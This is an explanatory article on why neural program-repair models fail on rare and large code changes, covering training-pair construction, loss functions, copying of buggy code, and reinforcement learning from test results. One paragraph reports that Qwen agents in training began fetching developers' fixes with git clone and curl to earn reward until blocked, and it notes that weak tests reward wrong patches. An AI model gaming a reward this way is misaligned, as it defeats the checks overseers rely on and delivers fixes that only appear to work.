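# Why neural program-repair models fail on rare and large code changes

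## How a model learns to repair code from past commits

Automated program repair uses software to correct bugs in other software. A repair tool takes a faulty program and proposes a patch, a change to the source code that should remove the fault. Older tools search for a patch. GenProg generates many variants of a program by a process modelled on evolution, and PAR tries hand-written fix patterns. Neural program repair, which dates from the late 2010s, uses a neural network to learn fix patterns from corrections that programmers have already made. Sites such as GitHub store the history of millions of projects as commits, which are recorded changes with a short message attached. A bug-fixing commit preserves both the faulty code and its correction.

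Neural program-repair models nearly always produce output that looks like proper code, but much of it is wrong, and they tend to do worst on large or unusual fixes. This is partly because of how researchers turn commits into training examples, and partly because of what the training measures. Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2019) worked through the whole process for Java in *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, and later researchers widely adopted their datasets.

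### From a commit to a training pair

The first step is to find commits that fix bugs. Tufano and colleagues took every public GitHub event from March 2011 to October 2017 and kept the commits whose message contained "fix" or "solve" together with "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error". That left about 10 million commits. To check this keyword filter, two team members read a sample of 384 commits and judged 97.6% to be real bug fixes. The team then removed non-Java files, files that the commit had newly created (these have no buggy version), and, to keep the fixes focused, any commit that touched more than five Java files. This left 787,178 commits.

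A small example comes from the short first version of the study, by Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Investigation into Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*. The buggy method is this:

```
public MyList checkList(MyList l) {
    if (l.size() < 0) {
        populateList(l);
    }
    return l;
}
```

A list cannot have fewer than zero elements, so the condition never holds and the method never fills an empty list. The developer's fix changes the 0 to a 1.

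Next, a tool called GumTree compares the file before and after the commit. It works on abstract syntax trees, in which every node is a grammatical unit of the program, such as an if statement, a method call or a literal number. GumTree matches the nodes of the two trees and lists the edit actions (insertions, deletions, moves and updates) that turn the first tree into the second. For `checkList`, the only edit action is an update to a literal inside an if statement. Every method with at least one edit action becomes a bug-fix pair, which consists of the method before and after the commit. The 787,178 commits yielded about 2.3 million pairs.

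This step already discards changes outside methods, as well as methods that the fix created or deleted. It also splits a fix that touched three methods into three separate examples, so a model cannot learn that the changes belonged together.

Names are the next obstacle, because programmers can always invent new ones, and a network that picks each output token from a fixed list cannot include them all. A token is the smallest unit of code, such as a keyword, a name or a bracket. The researchers therefore replaced names and literals with placeholders numbered in order of appearance, a step called abstraction. In the example, the type `MyList` becomes `TYPE_1`, the methods `checkList` and `populateList` become `METHOD_1` and `METHOD_2`, and every occurrence of the variable `l` becomes `VAR_1`. The faulty condition is now `VAR_1.size() < 0`.

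A table kept with the pair records which placeholder stands for which name. The name `size` and the number 0 are not replaced because they are among 272 "idioms", words so frequent in Java code that they are treated like keywords of the language. With abstraction and idioms, the whole vocabulary is about 430 tokens.

The idioms help determine which fixes the model can learn from. If the number 1 were not an idiom, the fixed version of `checkList` would contain `INT_1`, a placeholder that never occurs in the buggy version. If the model later proposed `INT_1` in a fix for another method that lacked this placeholder, there would be no way to tell which number it stood for. Tufano and colleagues give the example of a method that should return the smallest element of a list but returns the first one. The fix calls a different method, `min`, and the pair is usable only because `min` is an idiom.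 The data excludes any fix that needs a name found in neither the buggy method nor the idiom list.

Further filters removed pairs that did not parse, pairs whose two halves became identical after abstraction, pairs with more than 100 edit actions (three quarters of all pairs had 14 or fewer), and methods longer than 100 tokens. This left 58,350 small methods, of up to 50 tokens, and 65,455 medium ones, of 51 to 100 tokens, which together make up roughly 5% of the original 2.3 million pairs. The training data thus excluded the largest changes by design, which limits what anyone can conclude from a failure on a large change.

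Finally, the researchers removed duplicates and randomly split each set into 80% for training, 10% for validation (choosing among model designs) and 10% for the final test.

### What the network learns

The network itself comes from machine translation. It is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes in one sequence of tokens and produces another, and here the "source language" is buggy code and the "target language" is fixed code. Hata, Shihab and Neubig (2018), in *Learning to Generate Corrective Patches Using Neural Machine Translation*, write out the probability at its core. If x is the buggy code and y the proposed fix, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

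$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a whole fix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the buggy code and the tokens before it. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The joint probability of a token sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 0.99, it would give the 29 tokens of the fixed `checkList` a joint probability of about 0.75 and a 100-token method about 0.37.

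Training adjusts the network's weights to make the developer's version more probable. It minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all tokens of all the developers' fixes. A token the model predicted with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum (using natural logarithms), and one predicted with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. After each batch of examples, the stochastic gradient descent algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum.

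Two features of this sum matter for all the failures described later. First, it has one term per token, and in `checkList` 28 of the 29 tokens are the same before and after the fix, so only one term concerns the repair. Second, it has one set of terms per example, so an edit found in thousands of pairs influences the weights thousands of times, while an edit found in three pairs does so only three times. The sum does not measure whether the resulting program works.

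The model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a recurrent network that processes the buggy code one token at a time, updating a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the tokens so far. Tufano and colleagues ran it in both directions, so each token's vector reflects the code on either side. The decoder then produces the fix token by token.

In the simplest design the encoder hands over only its last vector, and the entire method has to fit into it. Attention removes that bottleneck. Before each output token, the decoder computes a weight for every input token and forms the weighted average of all the encoder's vectors:

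$$c_i = \sum_{t} a_{it} h_t$$

Here hₜ is the encoder's vector for input token t, and aᵢₜ is the weight of that token when the decoder produces output token i. When the decoder reaches the number in `if (VAR_1.size() < …)`, for instance, useful weights would be highest for the old 0, the `<` sign and the call to `size`. The model learns to compute these weights while it learns the rest of the task.

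After training, the model generates code from its predicted probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and cannot revise it later. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial outputs, so it is the same as greedy decoding when k = 1. With k = 3 and 430 possible tokens, each step produces 1,290 extended sequences, and the search keeps the three most probable. In an example from Tufano and colleagues, the three candidates for the first token are `public`, `void` and `private`. One step later, the three best sequences all begin with `public`, so the search has dropped the other two. The search ends with k candidate patches when every remaining sequence has reached an end marker.

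The last step undoes the abstraction. A program looks up each placeholder in the table for that method, replaces `VAR_1` with `l` and `METHOD_1` with `checkList`, and indents the result.

### One guess per bug

One model learned from the small methods and another from the medium methods. Training took six hours for the first and fifteen for the second on a server with three consumer graphics cards. Each model then produced one candidate fix per bug for test methods outside its training data. The output parsed for 99% of small methods and 98% of medium ones. It matched the developer's fix exactly for 9.22% of small methods (538 of 5,835) and 3.22% of medium ones (211 of 6,545), and these shares rise considerably when the models may produce more candidates per bug.

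Neither measure gives the number of patches that work. A method can parse and still fail to compile, while exact match counts a patch as wrong if it does the same job with different code. The researchers didn't compile the patches or run any tests, because that would have meant downloading and building thousands of projects. The real single-guess success rates are therefore higher than 9.22% and 3.22%, but the study doesn't show by how much. Even so, the gap between 99% and 9% is probably too large to be explained by differences in wording alone.

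The authors suggest that the models scored lower on medium methods because a longer method offers more places where a change could go. The models also did worse on CodRep, a collection of fixes that other researchers had assembled. With a single guess per method, they matched the developer's fix for 65 of 3,027 small methods (2.14%) and about 0.4% of medium ones. One possible reason, the authors say, is that CodRep has its own frequent names, and they did not adjust their idiom list to include them.

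They also printed five failed repairs, each next to the developer's fix, and suggested what had gone wrong. In two cases, the developer had made several changes at once. One fix needed a new statement, and another needed a null check, which tests that a variable refers to an object before the program uses it. In the remaining case, the model seems to have misapplied an edit that is common in the training data. According to three of the five explanations, the right pattern was probably too rare in training or a wrong one too common. They hedged the explanations with "likely" and "could be" and ran no experiment to check them.

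### From Ratchet to coding agents

The 2019 study was one of several attempts at the same idea. Ratchet, the system of Hata and colleagues, learned from individual changed statements in the histories of five Java projects, and 98.7% of its outputs were syntactically valid. *SequenceR* (Chen, Kommrusch and colleagues, 2019) predicted a single replacement line. Hata and colleagues ignored changes that only added or only deleted statements, and Chen and colleagues left out added and deleted lines, so neither system was trained on fixes that only added missing statements or lines.

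SequenceR brought two lasting improvements. Its input includes the surrounding class as well as the faulty method, up to 1,000 tokens, and its copy mechanism lets the network take a token directly from the input at each step, even a rare name that is not in its vocabulary. Copying is important because Chen and colleagues kept only the 1,000 most common of the 567,304 different tokens in their training data. On 1,116 one-line fixes in short methods, SequenceR produced the developer's line in 30.8% of cases, compared with 14.1% for the model of Tufano and colleagues. The comparison somewhat favors SequenceR, which is given the number of the buggy line and has to write only that line, while the older model is given no location and has to reproduce the whole method.

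*Neural Program Repair* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 systems and found that much of their ingenuity went into handling names and context. CoCoNuT and CURE, for example, replaced only literals with placeholders and left names alone. CURE also broke rare words into smaller pieces so that no name was entirely unknown. Such designs only partly reduce a drawback of abstraction that Zhong and colleagues point out, which is that a model working on placeholders may be unable to correct a wrong string or number.

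Later repair systems use large language models, which have already learned from huge amounts of code and text before anyone trains them on repair, so they no longer need bug-fix pairs to learn Java. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, RepairLLaMA, which trains only 0.06% as many parameters as its base model contains. It uses about 4,000 curated pairs, a small fraction of the number Tufano and colleagues used.

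The August 2026 version of the survey covers 66 systems and sorts them by the main source of their ability to repair code. In 21, that source is fine-tuning (further training on repair data), and in 17 it is the wording and context of the prompt. Another 15 follow a procedure designed by a human, such as a loop that returns failed test results to the model. The other 13 are agents, in which the model itself determines which file to open, which command to run and when to stop. The earliest agents date from 2024, and eight of the 13 date from 2025. Yang and colleagues caution that these counts describe the systems they selected and may not hold for the whole field.

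### How repair models are built in 2026

The larger, modern counterpart of the bug-fix pair is the pull request, a proposed change that a project's members review before they accept it. It often links to the bug report (the "issue") that prompted it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started from 16.4 million pull requests. More than a third contained no change to core source code, a quarter appeared to come from bots, and a similar share had never been accepted. After filtering, 18.6% were left.

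These examples express a fix as search-and-replace blocks, each giving a passage to find and the text to replace it with, whereas the 2019 models had to write out the entire method. The researchers applied each example's blocks to the old code and kept the example only if the result matched the new code exactly. They added the text of the linked issues, limited the number of pull requests from any one project, and ended up with about 2 million examples in 12 languages. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on these examples, then fine-tuned it on the separate steps of finding the file, finding the place to edit and writing the edit. It scored 13.6 percentage points higher than the standard instruction-tuned model on SWE-bench Lite and 12.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, two sets of real GitHub issues.

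Zhu and colleagues kept only pull requests that modify at most five core files, which lowered the average from 3.0 files to 1.7. Tufano and colleagues had set a similar limit seven years earlier. Both teams deliberately excluded the widest changes from their training sets.

The larger change since 2019 is that developers now train models on the results of running code. The Qwen Team describe a full training process in their *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). They start with a general language model and continue its training on trillions of tokens, including whole repositories and pull requests rewritten as repair tasks. At this stage the model still mainly learns to predict the next token, so the frequency of a pattern in the data matters much as it did in 2019. The team then fine-tune on recorded agent sessions, and afterwards use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts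 tasks and receives a reward for completing them. They train separate specialist models for different kinds of work and finally transfer their skills into a single model, a step known as distillation.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose solutions a computer can check. The Qwen Team split pull requests into a buggy state, a fix and a set of tests, and built a runnable environment around each. They also planted bugs in working code, keeping a bug only if existing tests failed because of it and passed once they reverted the change. The planted bugs alone supplied about 800,000 tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026) uses a typical reward, which is 1 if every test that the bug had broken now passes and every test that passed before still does, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a correct patch earns full reward even if it looks nothing like the developer's, but a wrong patch also earns full reward if the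 tests fail to catch it.

A model can also earn this kind of reward by taking shortcuts. As training went on, the Qwen agents began to fetch the developer's fix from GitHub with commands such as `git clone` and `curl`, until the team blocked the commands that made this possible. With the block in place, the finished model resolved about 71% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

Other groups are working to supply more tests and tasks. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model both to repair the code and to write a test that reproduces the reported bug. *CodeMidas* (2026) improved a model's results on five outside benchmarks by training it on 5,545 tasks built from existing codebases.

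The strongest models come from companies that publish less about their training. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports June 2026 launch scores of 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks. The Qwen model, which activates only 3 billion parameters at a time, reaches about 43% at best. Fable 5 has since had a successor, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes as an agent that can work on a problem for days, check its own results and direct other agents.

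## Why wrong patches are usually well formed

A patch can meet four standards, each stricter than the last. It parses if it follows the programming language's grammar. It compiles if, in addition, every name refers to something that exists and the types fit together. It is plausible if the patched program also passes the available tests. It is correct if the patched program behaves as it would with the developer's fix on every input, tested or not.

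The following Java method should return the largest number in an array, but it returns 0 when all the numbers are negative:

```
static int largest(int[] values) {
    int best = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v > best) best = v;
    }
    return best;
}
```

Suppose the project has two tests. One expects 9 for the numbers 4, 9 and 2. The other, which exposes the bug, expects −1 for the numbers −3 and −1. The developer changes the second line to `int best = values[0];`. Other versions of that line get different distances:

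| Second line | Parses | Compiles | Passes both tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int best = values[0;` | no | no | no | no |
| `int best = first;` | yes | no | no | no |
| `int best = 1;` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `int best = -1;` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `int best = values[values.length - 1];` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The second version fails to compile because there is no variable called `first`. The fourth passes both tests but returns −1 for the numbers −7 and −4. The fifth starts from the last element instead of the first, which makes no difference because the loop examines every element, but exact match would still count it as wrong.

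Like the third version, the original buggy line parses and compiles but fails a test. A model that returns its input unchanged therefore produces code that parses and compiles.

### What the training loss measures

The loss described earlier depends only on the probability that the model gives to each token of the developer's version. Take a method of 50 tokens in which the fix replaces three. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each of the 47 copied tokens and 0.2 to each of the three edited ones. The mean loss per token is

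$$\frac{47 \times (-\ln 0.99) + 3 \times (-\ln 0.2)}{50} = \frac{0.472 + 4.828}{50} \approx 0.106$$

A model that spread its probability evenly over the 430-token vocabulary of Tufano and colleagues would have a mean loss of ln 430, or about 6.06. Training has removed 98% of that. Yet the probability of the complete fix is

$$0.99^{47} \times 0.2^{3} \approx 0.624 \times 0.008 \approx 0.005$$

or one in 200. If the model gave each edited token 0.5 instead of 0.2, the mean loss would fall by only another 0.055, but the complete fix would become almost 16 times as likely.

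The three edited tokens account for 91% of the remaining loss, so training does push the model to improve on them, but the right edit is harder to learn than grammar. Grammar rules are the same in every example. An opening bracket follows `if`, and every opening bracket must be closed. Tufano and colleagues and Hata and colleagues also removed pairs that did not parse, so every target in their training data was syntactically valid Java. The right edit differs from bug to bug and depends on what the method is supposed to do, which may not be clear from the input. Writing code that compiles falls between the two in difficulty, because the rules are general but applying them requires knowing names and types that are often defined in other files.

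Ratchet learned Java's grammar from little data. It trained on between about 1,500 and 10,000 pairs per project, with no description of the language, yet 230 of its 233 outputs for buggy statements were syntactically valid. Hata and colleagues tested validity by putting each statement into a dummy method and parsing it, so the figure covers only the first of the four properties.

Accuracy varied much more, with F1 scores ranging from 0.29 for the Hadoop project to 0.83 for Wicket, although Wicket supplied only seven of the test statements. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed fixes that were right) and recall (the share of bugs that received a right fix). When the team tried the same models on 492 changes that were not bug fixes, F1 fell to between 0.07 and 0.49, but in four of the five projects at least 98% of the outputs still parsed.

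Even the higher scores came under easy conditions. Every token in the test statements had occurred in training, and Ratchet reused the old method arguments instead of predicting new ones. In four of the five projects, looking up an identical old statement in the project's history gave as many correct fixes as the network. Much of the network's accuracy in those projects probably came from repeating changes programmers had made before.

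Outside those conditions, Ratchet produced some typical well-formed errors. In one case, the developer changed the type in `FSDataOutputStream fos = null;` to `HdfsDataOutputStream`. Ratchet made the same change but also renamed the variable, giving `HdfsDataOutputStream copyError = null;`. The name `fos` had never occurred among the corrected statements in its training data. The new statement is valid Java, but any later line that uses `fos` would not compile.

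### Why models return the bug unchanged

In the 50-token example, the model gave each edited token a probability of 0.2. Suppose it gave 0.7 to the old, faulty token that each one replaces. With the other 47 probabilities unchanged, the original method has a probability of 0.624 × 0.7³, or about 0.21, which is 43 times the probability of the correct fix. Greedy decoding picks the old token at all three positions and returns the faulty method unchanged. The mean loss is still 0.106 because it depends only on the probabilities of the correct tokens.

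These probabilities are reasonable when a model cannot tell where the bug is. If one token in 50 is wrong, the old token is the best guess at almost any position. No pair in the training data leaves the method unchanged, so an ideal model would learn that something has to change. But *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2022) reports that repair models regularly return the buggy code as their patch.

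Copying also does well on measures of textual similarity. One such measure is BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the short runs of tokens an output shares with a reference text. In *FixEval* (2022), a benchmark built on programming problems, returning the bug unchanged beat the trained models on every overlap measure except exact match. On the medium methods of Tufano and colleagues, an unchanged bug has a BLEU score of about 91 out of 100. CodeT5, a model pre-trained on code, scores about 88, even though it reproduces 14% of the fixes exactly. *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a benchmark collection that includes the Tufano dataset, therefore uses exact match as its overall measure for repair.

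Unchanged code does not always score higher than a model's output on overlap with the correct revision. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), where the model also sees a reviewer's comment, unchanged code scored 58.75 and the best model scored 82.61, but that model produced the exact revision in about 30% of cases.

In *Syntax Is Not Enough*, Samant (2025) reports what looks like an extreme case of copying. Samant fine-tuned the 60-million-parameter CodeT5-small on 52,364 of the medium pairs. After half a pass through the data, 89% of the model's outputs parsed, and by the end of training 94% did. Validation loss fell to 0.076, lower than in the worked example above. Yet none of the outputs matched the developer's fix, and in eight of ten inspected cases the model returned the buggy code unchanged. In one of those eight, the fix called a method on `VAR_2`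 instead of `VAR_1`, but the model kept `VAR_1`.

The 80% copying rate in the abstract is based on ten cases, which the abstract doesn't mention. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The complete absence of exact matches is harder to accept. The same small model scored 10.92% on the same medium methods in its developers' tests, and even the recurrent network of 2019 reached 3.22%. A model with a 10.92% success rate would score zero on ten cases about 31% of the time, but Samant also reports zero at every validation checkpoint. The syntax checks at those checkpoints used 100 random examples. If the exact-match checks did too, a model with that success rate would score zero in only about one check in 100,000.

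The cause is therefore more likely to be something particular to this experiment than a general inability of small models. One possible cause is the character-by-character comparison, which would count a difference in spacing as a failure. Samant attributes at least one near miss to formatting. The average normalised edit distance between the outputs and the developers' fixes was 0.37 (0 means identical). This also fits badly with the copying rate, because a bug and its fix share most of their text, so copies should be much closer to the fixes. The 94% agrees with other studies, but the zero and the 80% need to be replicated on more cases.

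### Writing only the edit

If copying takes up so much of the training, one remedy is to stop training the model to copy. Ding and Devanbu (2020) tried this in *Patching as Translation*, as part of a broader test of the comparison between patching and translation. They collected about 60,000 one-line Java fixes and trained a Transformer to turn each buggy line into the fixed one.

A programmer who fixes a bug changes what the code means but keeps nearly every word, unlike a translator, who replaces nearly all the words to convey the same meaning. In 51.1% of the fixes, only one token differed from the buggy code. On a BLEU scale from 0 to 1, the buggy lines scored 0.61 against their fixes, while the best translation systems of the time scored about 0.4 against human translations.

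The network learned in two phases. In the first ten passes through the data, it learned mainly to copy, reaching about 83% accuracy on individual tokens but only 4.5% on complete fixes. In later passes, token accuracy rose by two points, while the share of complete fixes nearly tripled. Judged by token accuracy alone, training would have seemed almost finished after ten passes, although the network had yet to gain most of its repair ability.

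Ding and Devanbu also found that the buggy line often does not determine the fix. For each test bug, they looked up the most similar bugs in the training data. In 173 of these comparisons, the two buggy lines were identical by their measure, but about half of those pairs had fixes with little in common. For example, one developer changed `LOG.error(e);` to `LOG.warn(e);`, while another kept the `error` call and added a message. A model trained on the line alone cannot learn which of the two fixes a new project needs, however much training it gets.

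Their alternative model outputs an edit. It points to where in the line the change begins and where the deleted part ends, then writes only the new tokens. Leaving the copied tokens out of the output removes most of the reward for copying. On test data without duplicates, the edit model's first guess was right for 4.31% of bugs, compared with 3.30% for the model that wrote the whole line. With 25 guesses per bug, it did slightly worse, at 7.83% against 8.20%. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to settle on one pair of positions with high confidence, so that all 25 guesses changed the same place.

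The edit model's first-guess accuracy was almost a third higher, which suggests that copying does real harm. But the edit model still got more than 95% of the bugs wrong, so most of the difficulty must lie in choosing the edit. Adding 500 tokens of surrounding code lowered the accuracy of both models, although it might have been expected to help with that choice. The authors could not explain the drop.

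### Adding the compiler and the tests to the loss

Ye and colleagues changed the loss because ordinary training can favor a patch that doesn't compile over one that works. Their example is Math-11, a bug from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with tests. The faulty code computes `-dim / 2` with whole numbers and so loses the fraction. The developer changed it to `-0.5 * dim`. One candidate patch, `-d * dim`, doesn't compile because the program has no variable `d`, but it differs from the developer's version in only one token, and its loss is 0.1157. Another candidate, `-dim / 2d`, gives the right result because `2d` is Java's way of writing 2 as a decimal number, but it differs in three tokens and has a higher loss, 0.4224.

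Their system, RewardRepair, first trains in the usual way on about 3.5 million pairs. A second phase uses 123 bugs for which the team could compile the program and run its tests. The model proposes a patch, and four checks follow in order:

1. Does the patch differ from the buggy code?
2. Does it compile?
3. Does it pass the developers' tests?
4. Does it pass further tests, which a program generated from the behaviour of the developer's fix?

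The outcome for each patch sets a reward R, and training multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 − R. R is −0.4 for a patch that leaves the buggy code unchanged, which increases the loss more than the −0.2 for a patch that does not compile. R is 0.2 for a patch that only compiles, 0.4 for one that also passes the developers' tests, and 0.6 for one that passes all the checks.

This is a fairly mild correction. With these values, the loss of the broken patch, `-d * dim`, rises to 0.139, which is still lower than the 0.169 that `-dim / 2d` falls to if it passes every test. The multiplier also changes only how strongly the model's weights move. They still move towards the developer's exact wording, even when the model generates a different fix that is equally good.

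Of RewardRepair's 30 most probable patches for each bug, 45.3% compiled on average, compared with 39% for CURE, the best of the earlier systems in the comparison. CURE achieves its rate by filtering out invalid names as it generates patches, which RewardRepair does not do. RewardRepair's rate fell to 37.5% for the top 100 patches and 33.1% for the top 200. Ye and colleagues do not report how many patches compiled without the second phase, so part of the advantage over CURE could come from other differences between the systems.

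These figures are far below the 98% or 99% for parsing because compiling is a harder test, and because they cover long lists of candidates rather than only the first guess. Among 1,883 patches that failed to compile, the most common error was a name that the compiler could not find (606 cases). About 30% had syntax errors, such as an expression that starts with an illegal symbol. Candidates further down the list are also less likely to parse.

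For correct patches, the team did compare the system with and without the second phase. Given the fault's location, RewardRepair correctly fixed 193 of 901 bugs after ordinary training and 207 after both phases. A patch counted as correct if it was identical to the developer's or at least two of the authors judged it correct. The gain of 14 bugs is small, but it appeared on all four benchmarks, and the second phase of training used only 123 extra bugs. The study has no control in which the model trains on the same 123 bugs with the ordinary loss, so some of the gain may come from the new examples themselves.

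### Training on test results in 2025 and 2026

Current code models usually learn first by imitating recorded solutions and then through the reinforcement learning described earlier, which rewards patches that pass the tests, whether or not they match the text of the developer's fix. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a patch that leaves the bug unchanged gets no reward because the test that exposes the bug still fails.

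In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of training on the same 32-billion-parameter model. Before any repair training, the model solved 17.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning it to imitate a stronger model's patches raised the share to 23.4%. Reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that had learned from test runs to score patches, then raised it to 38.3%. Imitation thus added 5.6 percentage points, even though it used only patches that passed all tests, and reinforcement learning added 14.9.

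One of their experiments is directly relevant to copying, because a patch in their format contains unchanged lines around the edit. When the reward was spread evenly over all tokens, the model solved 37.6% of the issues. It solved 40.7% when another model assigned the reward only to the edited lines and gave more to those that seemed to matter most. The gain was larger on Defects4J, from 17.8% to 24.8%, although the training data contained no Java.

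Other groups report smaller but similar gains from reinforcement learning:

- In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), a reward for correctness alone raised the share of solved issues from 35.2% after imitation to 39.6%. Adding a reward for the quality of the agent's own checks brought it to 43.0%.
- In *SWE-Master* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model went from 27.6% to 33.4%.
- In *SWE-Universe* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model rose from about 32% to a peak of 42% on a test set in several programming languages.

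Imitation remains necessary because a reward can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. In *ExecCritic*, when a model was trained to write tests without imitation first, its attempts were often invalid or all scored zero, which left it nothing to learn from. Some developers therefore add rewards that do not depend on a full pass. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes one system, AdaPatcher, that also rewards patches for changing little, which could bring back some of the earlier tendency to stay close to the original code.

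Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a model by comparing eight attempts at the same task and reinforcing what the better ones did. They calculate that if each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail 66% of the time, and with a pass-or-fail reward the model then has no better attempt to learn from. They therefore gave partial credit for each requested behaviour that worked, but no reward if the patch broke anything that had worked before. After training on 1,700 tasks, Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 requests for new features.

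The untrained Kimi model's failures differ greatly from those of 2019. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE, out of 83, passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failed attempts broke no existing test. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built almost the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. Another task required default values to work in both named and unnamed functions. The model handled and tested only unnamed functions, so its own tests all passed.

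After training, the model began with the named example from the specification and then tried other variants. Mehta and colleagues saw similar changes in other tasks, but they read only pairs from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so their reading can't establish how often the old behavior persists. The reward also checks nothing beyond the third property, so a patch like `int best = -1;` would still earn full credit.

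## Rare edits and how often they appear in training

A model first learns edits by imitating examples, so it may never propose an edit that few of those examples contain. Training on test results would not help in that case, because it can only strengthen edits the model already writes now and then. Tufano and colleagues suspected that the frequency of patterns in the training data caused three of the five failures they printed, but they did not test this. Later researchers did, and found that models do worse on rare edits. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from rarity, because the rare edits in these studies are often also larger or harder.

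### Three kinds of rarity

A fix is rare in type when it needs an edit that few training examples contain. A fix is rare as a combination when each of its edits is common but few examples contain all of them. A fix has an unfamiliar context when the edit is common but few examples have similar surrounding code.

The fix to `checkList`, which changes a 0 to a 1 in a condition, is a common type of edit, since developers often correct numbers in comparisons. If the developer had also made the method `static` and moved the call to `populateList` out of the if statement, each edit would still be common, but perhaps no other fix would combine all three. If the 0 had instead become a 1 in a routine that decodes radio signals with long chains of bit operations, the type of edit would be just as common, but the model might never have been trained on similar surrounding code.

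A combination of edits is usually much rarer than each edit alone. Tufano and colleagues trained on about 47,000 small methods. Two edit types that each occur in 1% of fixes would each appear about 470 times in that set but, if they were independent, would appear together only about five times. Real edits often go together (a developer who deletes a variable also deletes its uses), so some pairs are more common than this and others don't occur at all.

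How rare an edit is also depends on how finely edits are divided into types. Tufano and colleagues count operations on the syntax tree, such as "insert a literal into a binary operation", whatever the literal is. Counting the insertion of `0` and the insertion of `1` as different types makes many more types rare.

### Familiar operations, failed fixes

Even when edits are counted coarsely, by type of tree operation, their frequencies are very uneven. In the small-method test set, developers used 600 types of operation to fix 5,835 bugs, but only 87 types occur in more than 1% of the fixes. The other 513 each occur in at most 58. The average fix takes 4.5 operations, so a fix made mostly of common operations can easily include a rare one.

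With one guess per bug, the models' correct fixes contained 28% of the 600 operation types in the small test set and 16% of the 690 types in the medium set. More guesses raised the share to at most 64%. Yet Tufano and colleagues reported that the operations their models had learned would, in theory, cover 94% of the fixes in the small set and 84% of those in the medium set.

The percentages differ so much because the low ones are shares of operation types and the high ones are shares of fixes. To calculate theoretical coverage, the researchers listed every operation that occurs in at least one fix the model got right, then counted the test fixes that need only operations from that list. If 90 of 100 fixes use only operation A and the other ten each use a different rare operation, a model that has learned only A has learned one of the eleven types but covers 90% of the fixes.

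The models often failed even on covered fixes. With 50 guesses per bug, apparently the same setting that produced the 94% and 84% coverage figures, they reproduced about 50% of the small fixes and 29% of the medium ones. Every fix they got right was covered, so for 44% of the small fixes and 55% of the medium ones, the model failed although it had used every necessary operation correctly elsewhere. These cases make up 88% of the failures on small methods and 78% of those on medium methods.

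This definition of learning is generous, since one correct use is enough. In the correct fixes, deleting a method call from a block occurs 1,774 times, while the tenth most common update occurs only 33 times. The measure also doesn't account for where in the method an operation belongs, which literal or variable it needs, or whether the model has seen the same operations together. But it rules out the simplest explanation, that the models failed mainly because the necessary operations were too rare to learn at all.

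### Accuracy on common and rare edits

Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the finer count in *The Devil is in the Tails*. They studied a task close to bug fixing, in which the model receives a piece of code and a reviewer's comment and has to write the revised code. An edit type here is a pair of tokens, one from before the edit and one from after, with one side left empty for a pure insertion or deletion. Of the 42,825 types in the data, the 272 most frequent account for half of all occurrences. These are the head of the distribution, and the other 42,553 are the tail.

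To express this skew as one number, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

$$G = \frac{1}{n^2\,\bar{x}} \sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|$$

Here xᵢ is the number of times edit type i occurs, n is the number of types, and x̄ is the mean number of occurrences per type. The sum includes each pair of types once. Suppose four types occur 97, 1, 1 and 1 times. The frequent type differs from each of the other three by 96, and those three do not differ from each other, so the sum is 3 × 96 = 288. Dividing it by 16 × 25 = 400 gives a G of 0.72. If all four types occurred 25 times, G would be 0. The maximum G is 0.75 for four types and approaches 1 as the number of types grows. The code-revision data has a G of 0.932, compared with 0.524 to 0.825 for four image collections that computer-vision researchers use to study long tails.

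A revision usually contains several edits, so Zhou and colleagues needed a rarity score for the whole revision. They added up the reciprocals of the frequencies:

$$s = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\mathrm{freq}(x_i)}$$

In one of their examples, a developer changes a method from `public` to `protected`. Deleting `public` occurs 565 times in the data and inserting `protected` 79 times, so the score is 1/565 + 1/79, or about 0.014. T5-Review, one of the models they tested, deleted `public` correctly but failed to insert `protected`. They put the lower-scoring half of the test set in the head and the other half in the tail, and measured exact matches in each. The table also gives results with focal loss, a remedy described below.

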